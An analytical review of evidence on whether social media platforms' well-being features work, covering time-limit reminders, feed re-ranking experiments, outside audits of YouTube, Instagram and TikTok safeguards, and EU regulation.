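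Instagram made the reminder the default for teenagers when it introduced Teen Accounts in September 2024. Mosseri testified that this made the earlier low uptake "entirely moot" and that usage had since improved significantly. The states' lawyer pointed out that the change came after the states had sued in 2023. Mosseri denied stalling. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in landmark trial*, he said "Most teens didn't want it" and that Instagram had gone ahead anyway. He also objected to the focus on one feature, saying there are "no silver bullets" and the company has to do many things that add up.

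Turning the reminder on by default solves the problem of adoption, but teenagers can still dismiss it and keep scrolling. If only about a tenth of the people who chose the reminder took the break, people who never asked for it may take it even less often. None of the trial coverage reports how many minutes the reminder saves or how teenagers felt with it. Mosseri said the notifications "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped".

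It also seems likely that many teenagers wanted help. Wells and colleagues reported that company researchers had found teenagers regularly said they wanted to spend less time on Instagram but lacked the self-control. An Instagram research manager said teenagers disliked how long they spent on the app but felt "they have to be present". Such a teenager might leave a reminder off because their friends are still online, even if they are unhappy with the time they spend.

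### TikTok's 60-minute limit

TikTok's time limit for under-18s was on by default from the start, so low adoption was never the main obstacle. In a 2024 complaint against the company, Kentucky's attorney general alleged that TikTok's own tests had found almost no effect, with teenagers' use falling from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, or 1.4%. The state had blacked out these passages, but Kentucky Public Radio was able to read them and reported what they said.

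With an average of 107 minutes, many teenagers were evidently entering the passcode and carrying on.

The attorney general's complaint also alleges that TikTok judged the tool by three measures other than a reduction in the time teenagers spent on the app, the first of which was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". A project manager allegedly wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." TikTok had announced the passcode as a way to make teenagers decide actively whether to continue. The limit could achieve that without reducing their time on the app, but the measures quoted in the complaint wouldn't have shown whether it did.

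A TikTok spokesman responded that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. He cited the default limit as one of the safety features the company had introduced voluntarily. The published passages don't give the size of the test or its margin of error, and they come from one side of a lawsuit. Still, TikTok didn't offer a different figure for the change in minutes.

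### Opt-in and default designs

The average effect of a feature on everyone eligible for it depends on how many people have it and how much it does for each of them:

average effect = share of users with the feature on × average effect on those users

Suppose that a reminder cuts daily use by ten minutes for teenagers who choose it. If 1.8% choose it, average use across all teenagers falls by 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds. Now suppose that the reminder is on by default and 80% leave it on, but it cuts their use by only two minutes because most of them never asked for it. Average use then falls by 1.6 minutes, which is about nine times as much but still only about the size of the change TikTok allegedly found.

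Turning on a weak feature by default therefore reaches more people but doesn't make the feature more effective. The self-set limits in the *Digital Addiction* experiment, which were harder to override, cut average use by more than ten times the percentage alleged for TikTok. Researchers guided those volunteers through the choice, so the gap probably overstates what Instagram or TikTok could achieve by copying the design. But most of the volunteers kept using limits that constrained them, which suggests that the way Instagram offered its reminder was at least part of the reason few people adopted it.

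Independent trials have also found benefits from restrictions much stricter than reminders. In *Smartphone screen time reduction improves mental health* (2025), Pieh, Humer and colleagues asked a random half of 111 students to limit their phone use to two hours a day for three weeks. Compared with the other students, they reported less stress and fewer depressive symptoms, and slept better. Their screen time quickly rose again afterwards. With about 55 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects larger than half a standard deviation, so its estimates may well be too high.

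In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025), 467 people installed software to block their phones' internet access for two weeks. Mood and attention improved, but only about a quarter kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days, even though all had volunteered. As in the deactivation studies, people's expectations may explain part of the improvement in both trials. Neither trial tested a prompt that users can dismiss with one tap.

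## Are users better off when a feed is not ranked for engagement?

Outside researchers have also changed how people's feeds rank posts, sometimes with a platform's help and sometimes with a browser extension that reorders the posts. No firm announced these changes as improvements for users, but they are the best controlled evidence on what re-ranking can do, because in most cases the researchers chose at random who got the new ranking.

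Discussions of this research often fail to distinguish three outcomes. A new ranking can make people more satisfied with the feed, improve their well-being, or benefit society, for instance by making people less hostile to their political opponents. A feed with more news might leave someone better informed and less hostile, yet be less pleasant to scroll and have no effect on their happiness.

### Newest posts first

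The joint project between Meta and outside academics that ran the deactivation study also tested the best-known alternative to engagement ranking, a feed that shows the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Randomly chosen American users of Facebook and Instagram got this feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020, while a control group kept the normal ranking.

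*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the share of posts from untrustworthy sources in Facebook feeds rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. People saw less from sources that shared their politics (48.1% of the feed instead of 53.7%) and slightly less from the other side (18.7% instead of 20.7%). On Instagram, the changes in untrustworthy and uncivil content weren't statistically significant.

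People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms, and they liked, commented and reshared less. They made up some of the difference by spending 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. But there was no detectable change in how hostile they were to the other party, how extreme they were on the issues, how well informed they were, or how likely they were to vote.

A companion experiment, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), kept the normal ranking but removed all reshared posts. It drew on 193,880 Facebook users who had agreed to take part, 1.3% of those who saw the invitation. The control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user, and the group without reshares spent 64% more, or about 5% less than the control group. People without reshares saw less political news and less from untrustworthy sources. Their polarization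 didn't change, and there was some evidence that they knew less about the news. Reshares apparently spread real news as well as untrustworthy content, so even the benefit to society from removing them was mixed.

None of this shows that either change made users happier. Ravi Iyer, who spent more than four years at Meta, and Schroeder conclude in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* (2023) that the chronological feed made people like what they saw less, which they think was predictable. A Facebook feed includes content from groups and pages and friends' comments, as well as friends' own posts, and sorting all of it by time removes any penalty for people who post constantly to get attention. A feed with only friends' original posts, newest first, would probably perform very differently.

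The experiment therefore compared engagement ranking with only one, rather crude, alternative. The fall in time spent is also hard to interpret, because users may have found the feed duller or just easier to stop using.

### What was in the comparison feed?

Meta helped to run these experiments, but the academics were unpaid, as in the deactivation study. Facebook (2020) promised not to veto their findings, though it could review papers to remove confidential or personal information. The team would register its hypotheses in advance, so that nobody could drop an unwelcome result unnoticed. The company also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, to observe the project and comment on it publicly.

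Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Wagner called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, but the primer reports that he also said Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". In an interview for Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he said that Meta paid for the study and that the academics could not see the raw data on individual users. They also depended on the company to tell them what it was doing to the normal feed.

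The normal feed changed partway through the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election, some of them designed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing the chronological feed with an emergency version of Meta's ranking, and they hadn't reported this.

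Using a separate Meta dataset on links to news articles, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy content fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures could account for a considerable part of that gap.

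A rough calculation suggests how much the emergency measures widened the gap between the two feeds. If the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's share was 59.1, a gap of 41%. If the measures had cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, that share would have been about 78 without them (59.1 / 0.76), and the gap would have been 22%. Most of the measures' effect came after 3 November, almost halfway through the experiment, so their average effect would be smaller than this. On the other hand, a surge in false claims about the election may have hidden part of their effect. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently. Facebook's ordinary ranking probably did show less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but by less than the published figure.

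Guess and colleagues published a response alongside the objection, according to Courthouse News. They had already acknowledged in their original paper that the results might have been different if they had used another ranking system as the comparison. That caveat is correct, but readers couldn't tell from it that the comparison changed during the study. Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly, though the researchers hadn't discussed them widely.

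The dispute is about what people saw, so it gives no reason to think that the chronological feed made them happier. It does weaken the claim that ordinary engagement ranking has no effect on polarization, because for about half the experiment the control group did not have the ordinary ranking.

### Do people want what the ranking picks?

Another approach is to ask people about the posts in their feed without changing the feed. Over two weeks in February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person, the researchers collected the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking put at the top and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all of them in random order, saying how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

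Comparing the ranked list with the chronological one separates the effect of the ranking from people's own choices about whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in either list, so any extra anger in the ranked list comes from the ranking. Asking people what they wanted to see adds information that their follows don't give, since a user might follow an account but want only its calmer tweets, and have no way to tell Twitter.

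Twitter's ranking selected more emotional tweets, and more tweets hostile to the other political party, than a chronological feed did. Participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets, and they didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose. The ranked tweets made people angrier, sadder and more anxious than the chronological ones did, but also happier, so it is hard to tell from these answers alone which list was better for someone's mood.

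Milli and colleagues also built a third list from the tweets people said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but it may have contained more tweets that agreed with the reader's politics. A feed based on it might please users while narrowing what they see. Nobody used this feed, so the study can't show whether people would have stayed with it or felt better after a month.

The mismatch seems to extend beyond politics. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. They asked people how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring for others, tradition and achievement, and used a language model to detect those values in posts. They then correlated each person's ranking of the values with the values in posts from accounts that person followed,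 and with the values that X's "For You" feed favoured. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means they are exactly opposed.

| Compared with people's stated values | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 |
| What the "For You" ranking amplifies, all users | −0.15 |
| What it amplifies, Democrats | −0.23 |
| What it amplifies, Republicans | −0.04 |

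People follow accounts that roughly reflect their values, but the ranking then shifts what they see away from those values. In a replication, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive, so the mismatch is much clearer for Democrats.

Replies may be part of the reason. The posts people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to matched them hardly at all, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People reply to things they object to, and X's formula gives a predicted reply far more weight than a predicted like. However, the evidence on replies is thin. It comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. A questionnaire about values in life is also an imperfect guide to what someone wants from a feed, since a person who puts caring for others first may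 use X to follow football.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) re-ranked people's own X feeds according to the values they said they wanted to see. The new order barely correlated with the original (0.06). In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people could tell which of two unlabelled feeds reflected their values, though this became harder when they adjusted several values at once. Recognising a feed doesn't show that people prefer it or are better off with it.

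Clicks are a poor measure of whether users are better off, partly because they depend on where a post appears. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular feed with the same posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds of someone choosing to read it by about 40%, but didn't change how people rated its quality, relevance or trustworthiness.

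### Re-ranking without the platform's help

Researchers can use a browser extension to change a feed without the platform's permission. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues used one to move hostile political posts down people's X feeds for ten days. Affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other, fell by about 2.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100, according to Stray and colleagues.

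Turning the algorithm off seems to have less effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues had people switch between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds. Stray and colleagues summarise the results as mixed for engagement and political opinions, with no change in affective polarization. This matches the result from Facebook and Instagram, and suggests that which posts a new ranking removes or promotes matters more than whether a platform stops ranking for engagement.

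The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested that idea on a much larger scale. Stray and colleagues held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. They tested the five algorithms on American users of Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the presidential election. The final sample was 9,386 people, with roughly 1,300 to 1,450 in each of the five algorithm groups and 2,700 in a control group that kept the platforms' own rankings.

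| Ranking | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defied party stereotypes |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value |
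| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed |

These were substantial changes. With either of the two bridging rankings, the average post moved by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50. The extension added the same short delay for everyone, so that differences between the groups wouldn't come from a slower page.

Participants knew that the researchers might make small changes to their feeds, but they weren't told which ranking they had. Their expectations are therefore much less likely to explain the results than in the deactivation studies.

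More than 250,000 people started the study's screening survey and 17,095 installed the extension, but many soon removed it. Only 3,739 answered the last survey, just before the inauguration in January. People dropped out at similar rates whichever ranking they had, which makes the comparison between groups fairer, but those who remained may not resemble ordinary users. Participants also had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer, because the extension couldn't change the feeds on their phones.

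Stray and colleagues measured social benefit mainly through affective polarization. Their closest measure of satisfaction with the feed was the Neely index, which covers recent experiences on each platform. They measured well-being with five statements used by the World Health Organization, such as "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits". All the effects below are in standard deviations. Lower polarization is an improvement, as are higher scores on the other two measures.

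| Ranking | Polarization | Reported experience | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064 | +0.013 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.016 |
| All five together | −0.027 | −0.038 | −0.003 |

Taken together, the new rankings slightly reduced polarization, slightly worsened people's reported experience and had no detectable effect on well-being. Trust in other people rose a little. Support for political violence, empathy with the other party and knowledge of the news didn't detectably change, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

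Polarization fell by about 1.5 points on the scale from 0 to 100, where the average gap between the parties was 40. Stray and colleagues compare this with two and a half years of the long-run rise in American polarization. But the change in points is significant only at the 10% level, with a margin of error from a 3-point fall to no change. The change in the combined index, which also includes how comfortable people are with having friends from each party, is significant at the usual 5% level.

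The evidence that people's experience got worse is firmer than the evidence that polarization fell. The researchers had planned to examine ten main outcomes, and a strict correction for that many tests requires a p-value below 0.005. Only the effect on experience meets that threshold. Still, the results of Piccardi and colleagues, and of an earlier experiment that had people subscribe to news from the other side, make it more believable that polarization fell.

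It is less clear what got worse, because the Neely index combines answers to four questions into one score. The questions ask whether people had a meaningful connection with someone, learned something useful, saw something that affected them badly, or saw something they considered bad for the world. Stray and colleagues describe the result in one place as more negative experiences and in another as fewer positive ones, but the two can't be told apart from the combined score.

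Time spent moved in different directions on different platforms, which is a problem for anyone who treats it as a measure of satisfaction.

| Change in minutes a day | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
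| Add News | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Simple average of the five | −0.29 | +0.13 | −0.12 |
| Reported overall effect | −0.37 | +0.32 | −0.20 |

The overall effects that Stray and colleagues report are almost identical to those in their supplement for the two bridging rankings combined, so they may not describe all five rankings. A simple average across the five gives smaller effects in the same directions. Either way, the changes amount to seconds. In the monitored browser, participants averaged about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and just under 2 on Reddit.

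This is fairly good news for platforms. Total time on the three sites fell by only about 2% on the reported figures, and two of the rankings under which people used X more were also the two that most clearly reduced polarization. But with Challenging Stereotypes, people spent longer on X and reported a worse experience across the platforms, so more use doesn't mean that users were more satisfied.

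### Could the null results hide an effect that matters?

The supplement puts the average effect on well-being at −0.003 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.019. The 95% confidence interval is:

−0.003 ± 1.96 × 0.019, or about −0.040 to +0.034

The experiment therefore rules out an average improvement as large as the 0.060 that people gained by leaving Facebook in 2020, but not an average improvement or loss of 0.02 or 0.03. Even an effect at the top of the interval would move a person only from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 51st, which they would be unlikely to notice.

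But a platform can apply a new ranking to a billion people with almost no burden on each of them, and a small average effect can include a larger benefit for a few. If a ranking improved the well-being of one user in 20 by 0.4 standard deviations and did nothing for the rest, the average effect would be 0.02. That change would be very worthwhile, but this experiment would probably have missed it. Stray and colleagues compared men with women, white participants with others, and Democrats with everyone else, but none of those groups obviously represents the people a feed is harming. The study also included no one under 18.

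The results for individual rankings are less precise. Each has a margin of error of about 0.055 on well-being, so the experiment can't rule out that one of them helped slightly while another did slight harm. The researchers also asked people in their feeds whether the platform was making them angry, sad or disgusted that day. They received only 2,297 answers, and the margin of error was more than half a point on a five-point scale, so the lack of a measured effect is very weak evidence that there was none.

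The most important limit is probably how little of participants' social media use the extension could reach. Participants averaged about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites in the monitored browser, counting days when they didn't visit, but about half said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. Most of what they saw was on phones and other platforms, where feeds kept their usual ranking.

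Nobody knows how the effect would grow if the new ranking covered more of people's use. Suppose it grew in proportion, and a platform tripled that coverage by changing the feed on phones as well. The interval would then run from about −0.12 to +0.10, wide enough to include a benefit or a harm larger than the effect of leaving Facebook. So the experiment is good evidence that re-ranking a small part of someone's social media doesn't noticeably change their life, but much weaker evidence about re-ranking all of it.

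Similar caution applies to the 2020 results on polarization. Those experiments could reliably detect effects of about 0.03 standard deviations or larger. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tested a different set of changes, found an effect of 0.027. The 2020 experiments could easily have missed an effect of that size, so their null results don't contradict the later finding.

Iyer and Schroeder argue that people's answers to broad questions about attitudes and well-being rarely change after short-term product changes, because everything else in their lives stays the same. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge fits this pattern, since it changed specific experiences but not general well-being. Iyer and Schroeder also cite an internal Facebook study, published by Gizmodo, in which large changes to the algorithm had no measurable effect on well-being or on how meaningful people found their time.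 Facebook's staff concluded that they should ask about specific experiences instead. The study may be the survey of the 2018 holdout that Gizmodo listed, but Iyer and Schroeder don't name it or say which changes it tested. If so, the closest thing to a direct test of the "meaningful social interactions" ranking found no benefit to users.

### When the feed is better for society and worse to use

Two rankings, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, account for most of the decline in reported experience. Stray and colleagues suggest three reasons: bad news is upsetting, people dislike posts that contradict their beliefs, and these rankings may have pushed out posts from accounts people had chosen to follow.

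The last explanation doesn't fit the other results very well. Add News inserted posts but didn't delete any, while Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones from accounts people didn't follow and had almost no effect on their experience. The content of the new posts is a more likely cause. The index may also penalise news that people value. Someone who reads an accurate report about a massacre may well say that they saw something that affected them badly, and still be glad they read it.

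Society's interests and the user's experience don't seem bound to conflict. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization by about as much as Add News did, and its effect on experience was small enough to be chance. It only reordered posts and comments that the platform had already selected, moving considerate ones up and insulting ones down. The comparison is only suggestive, because the ranking's true effect on experience could be anywhere from a loss of 0.05 to a gain of 0.02.

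Where the two conflict, it isn't obvious which serves the user. People might, on reflection, accept a slightly less pleasant feed in return for being better informed or less angry with their neighbours. They might equally object to a company adjusting their political feelings, particularly as participants in this experiment felt a little cooler towards their own party as well as a little warmer towards the other. Neither shift was significant on its own. If a platform made such a change and called it a well-being improvement, it would be describing a benefit to society as a benefit to the user.

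In their surveys, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge researchers didn't ask participants which feed they would rather keep. After six months, the researchers could have shown participants both versions, explained what each seemed to do, and let them choose. Those choices would have been better evidence of participants' considered interests than either the polarization index or the time they spent.

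## What have outside audits found about promised improvements?

Outsiders can check what a platform shows people without changing anyone's feed. Researchers, campaigners and regulators have done this for several well-being changes, though almost none of their checks measured how users felt. The results are mixed. YouTube recommended fewer conspiracy videos after 2019, but many of Instagram's protections for teenagers failed when testers tried them in 2025. The European Commission has provisionally concluded that TikTok's way of breaking up runs of harmful videos doesn't work.

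### How an audit works

In a test-account audit, researchers define the content they are looking for, such as videos that promote extreme dieting. They create accounts with a chosen age and country and script each account's behaviour, such as watching every diet video to the end and skipping everything else. They record each item the platform recommends and label it by hand or with a classifier, a program trained on hand-labelled examples. Then they compare the results across accounts that behaved differently. If two accounts differ in only one action, and the researchers repeat the comparison often enough, a consistent difference between the feeds is an effect of that action.

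Scripted test accounts show how a platform treats a user who behaves like the script, but not how many real users behave that way. Most teenagers watch a wider range of videos than an account that watches only diet videos. Platforms also run their own experiments, so two test accounts may be using different versions of the product. TikTok reportedly switched off one safeguard for about 10% of its American users in 2022. An audit with five American accounts would then have had a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one without the safeguard.

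In a data-donation study, volunteers share a record of what they saw on a platform. Some install a browser extension that copies each recommendation as it appears, and others download their history from the platform and send it to the researchers. The researchers remove identifying details, label the items and count how many of each kind every person saw. They can then see how unevenly exposure is spread among real people, which they can't learn from test accounts. But volunteers may be unusual, and extensions usually miss what people see on their phones. Without further comparison, researchers also can't tell whether a video appeared because the recommender pushed it or because the person went looking for it.

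Audits that use test accounts or donated data usually measure only exposure, meaning what the platform shows people. Test accounts have no real user whose mood could be measured. Data donors could report their mood, but detecting a small change takes thousands of people, and usually only the platform can give one group a different feed. Measuring exposure can still test a promise like YouTube's to recommend fewer borderline videos, because that promise was about exposure.

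### YouTube's borderline videos

In a December 2019 post, YouTube reported more than 30 changes and said that people in the United States were spending an average of 70% less time watching borderline content and harmful misinformation recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. YouTube didn't publish the list of affected videos or the starting level, so outsiders couldn't repeat the calculation.

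*A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020), by Marc Faddoul, Guillaume Chaslot and Hany Farid, checked a related claim. Chaslot had been an engineer on YouTube's recommender. Over 15 months from October 2018, the researchers collected more than eight million "watch next" suggestions shown with videos from over 1,000 popular American information channels. A classifier estimated how likely each suggested video was to promote a conspiracy theory. Suggestions of conspiracy videos fell steeply in the months after YouTube's January 2019 announcement, then partly recovered, ending up about 40% less common than at the time of the announcement.

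The timing of the fall is consistent with the new policy working. A single measurement isn't enough, though, because an audit that stopped in spring 2019, before the recovery, would have reported a much larger success. The 40% doesn't contradict YouTube's 70%, because the 40% counts suggestions of conspiracy videos and the 70% counts minutes spent on a broader category. The audit also collected suggestions without logging in, so it couldn't measure what YouTube recommended to people who had been watching conspiracy videos for months, the group the policy was most supposed to help.

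*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues, used automated accounts that were given the viewing histories of real users. For each history, one bot kept watching what the real user had watched next, while others chose only from YouTube's recommendations, following a fixed rule. The bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material on average, and the gap was widest for the heaviest partisan viewers. When bots with partisan histories switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting the old preference within about 30 videos, though the homepage changed more slowly.

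This is good evidence that by then the recommender wasn't pushing the average viewer towards extremes. It is weaker evidence that the 2019 changes caused this, because there were no matching bots from before 2019 and because partisan videos are a different category from borderline ones.

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), by Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, used browsing records donated by 1,181 Americans. A small group who already scored high on measures of racial and gender resentment did most of the viewing of extremist channels, and they often arrived through subscriptions or links from other sites. YouTube's 70% figure excludes subscriptions by definition, so it could be accurate and still miss much of the viewing by the people most exposed.

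### Do the "not interested" buttons work?

YouTube also lets people reject recommendations. Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky tested these controls for the Mozilla Foundation in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). They used a browser extension, installed by 22,722 people, that added one "stop recommending" button to YouTube. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to groups in which the button sent YouTube different signals, or no signal in the control group. Research assistants judged whether pairs of videos were similar, and Mozilla used a model trained on their judgements to look for videos like the rejected ones among more than 500 million later recommendations.

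| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

If a person in the control group went on to see 100 videos like the one they rejected, a person whose button sent "not interested" would still see 89.

YouTube replied that the study didn't take into account how its systems work. It said its controls don't block whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. That is a fair objection to judging a button by whether it removes every similar video, since someone who rejects one aggressive interview may still want political news. But it also means that people who wanted to see no more of a topic had no button for that, and the label "not interested" doesn't make this clear.

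### Instagram's protections for teenagers

Arturo Béjar, who once led child-safety work at Meta, worked with academics from the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy and several campaign groups to test Instagram's protections for teenagers. Their report, *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), covers the safety tools Meta had promised in its announcements. For each tool, the testers wrote a scenario that a teenager, or an adult with bad intentions, might plausibly follow, and then tried it with test accounts.

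One outside audit tested 47 tools and rated 30 as ineffective or discontinued, nine as reducing harm but with limitations, and eight as working as promised. Slightly changing a blocked search term was sometimes enough to get around the block.

Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts and misstated how the tools work. It said teenagers placed under the new protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night.

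Both accounts could be accurate, since teenagers may well have seen less sensitive content on average while those who looked for it still found it easily. A scenario test shows that a safeguard can fail, but not how often it fails for real teenagers, and counting tools gives trivial and important ones equal weight. Meta's reply concerns average exposure, which matters more, but Meta did not provide the figures or comparison group needed to assess its claim.

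Meta took its "13+" content settings worldwide in June 2026, and PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) mentions an external adversarial audit behind the rollout, meaning a test in which people deliberately try to defeat a safeguard. In April, the European Commission preliminarily found that Instagram and Facebook had failed to keep out children under 13. This matters for every teenage protection, because a default setting can only protect people whose age the platform has estimated correctly.

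### Did TikTok break up runs of harmful videos?

In December 2021, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to break up runs of similar videos. Nearly two years later, Amnesty International published *Driven into Darkness* (2023), an audit that used accounts posing as 13-year-olds. After five or six hours, almost half of the videos shown to accounts that had signalled an interest in mental health were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times the share for accounts that had shown no such interest.

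TikTok therefore still showed long runs of such videos to accounts that behaved this way. The audit couldn't show whether the runs would have been even longer without TikTok's new measures. Only TikTok could make that comparison, because it controls which version each account gets.

TikTok kept the safeguard switched off for about 10% of its American users, roughly 15 million people, Fortune (2026) reported, citing a sealed company document that Bloomberg had revealed. One of those users was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote in a letter to TikTok (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2026) that an internal review examined the 7,563 videos he viewed in his last two weeks and found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggle and nearly 10% broke TikTok's own rules.

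One person's feed can't show what the safeguard would have changed for him or anyone else. That requires comparing the 10% who didn't have it with everyone else, and the senators asked for the complete results. They also asked why the control group included minors. Their letter accepts that companies commonly test whether features work. A holdout is also the only reliable way to learn whether an unproven safeguard works. What TikTok wanted to learn from it is harder to defend. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *US senators slam TikTok's 'depraved' experiment*, the document described the decision as a balance between safety and "the ability to measure impact on DAU", meaning daily active users. A survey of a small fraction of the holdout, and an equal number of people who had the safeguard, could have shown whether it improved their mood.

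A second TikTok experiment is in dispute. Novak Jones (2026), in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, reported that New York's lawsuit accuses TikTok of giving non-working versions of safety tools to thousands of people who had chosen to use them, including children. One of the tools was "Algo Refresh", which is supposed to reset a user's recommendations. Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026) reported that the experiments allegedly measured engagement and advertising revenue, and that TikTok disputes the allegations.

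A placebo, such as a reset button that does nothing, could control for the expectations that weaken every deactivation study. But researchers would have to get participants' consent beforehand and measure how they felt. A teenager who presses a reset button to escape distressing videos is asking for help, and a fake one would leave them wrongly believing they had received it.

### What happens after a user rejects a topic

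*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the most carefully controlled outside test of TikTok's feed, examined the user's own controls. The researchers found a way to copy a test account, so that several accounts could start with the same history and then behave differently. They ran the test on the mobile app 15 times, five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting, and each stage covered 200 videos from the main feed.

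1. An account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results, and then fully watched every video on the topic that appeared in its feed. Another account skipped everything.
2. The researchers made four copies of the interested account. Two watched videos on the topic and then marked them "not interested", while the other two skipped them within two seconds.
3. One account from each pair carried on as before. The other began watching the topic again.

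Both signals reduced unwanted material, and "not interested" was usually more effective. But it is hard to find, because users have to open the "share" menu or hold a finger on the video. Many of the accounts that began watching again soon had feeds dominated by the old topic. This happened more often with cooking and fitness than with sports betting.

Pressing "not interested" is a decision about the future, while watching a video is often an impulse. A feed that lets watching cancel an earlier "not interested" gives a momentary lapse more weight than the person's considered interests. TikTok could reasonably answer that someone who starts watching cooking videos again probably wants them, but showing betting videos again to someone trying to give up betting would be a serious fault. Kaplan and colleagues used test accounts, so they can't say how many people are in that position.

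On 6 November 2026, the European Commission issued its preliminary view that TikTok's "dispersion" techniques are ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that "not interested" stops working after a while (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). Investigators obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because the complaint is about repetition. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly ask for rather than on signals such as viewing time.

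The investigators had far better access than any academic, but they are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. TikTok can examine the evidence and challenge it. Until the Commission publishes more, outsiders can't tell whether "ineffective" meant no reduction in long runs of similar videos or too small a reduction.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives the Commission these powers. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, these platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to minors and to users' well-being, take measures to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. They must also give researchers access to data, including non-public data if a national regulator has approved the researchers and their project.

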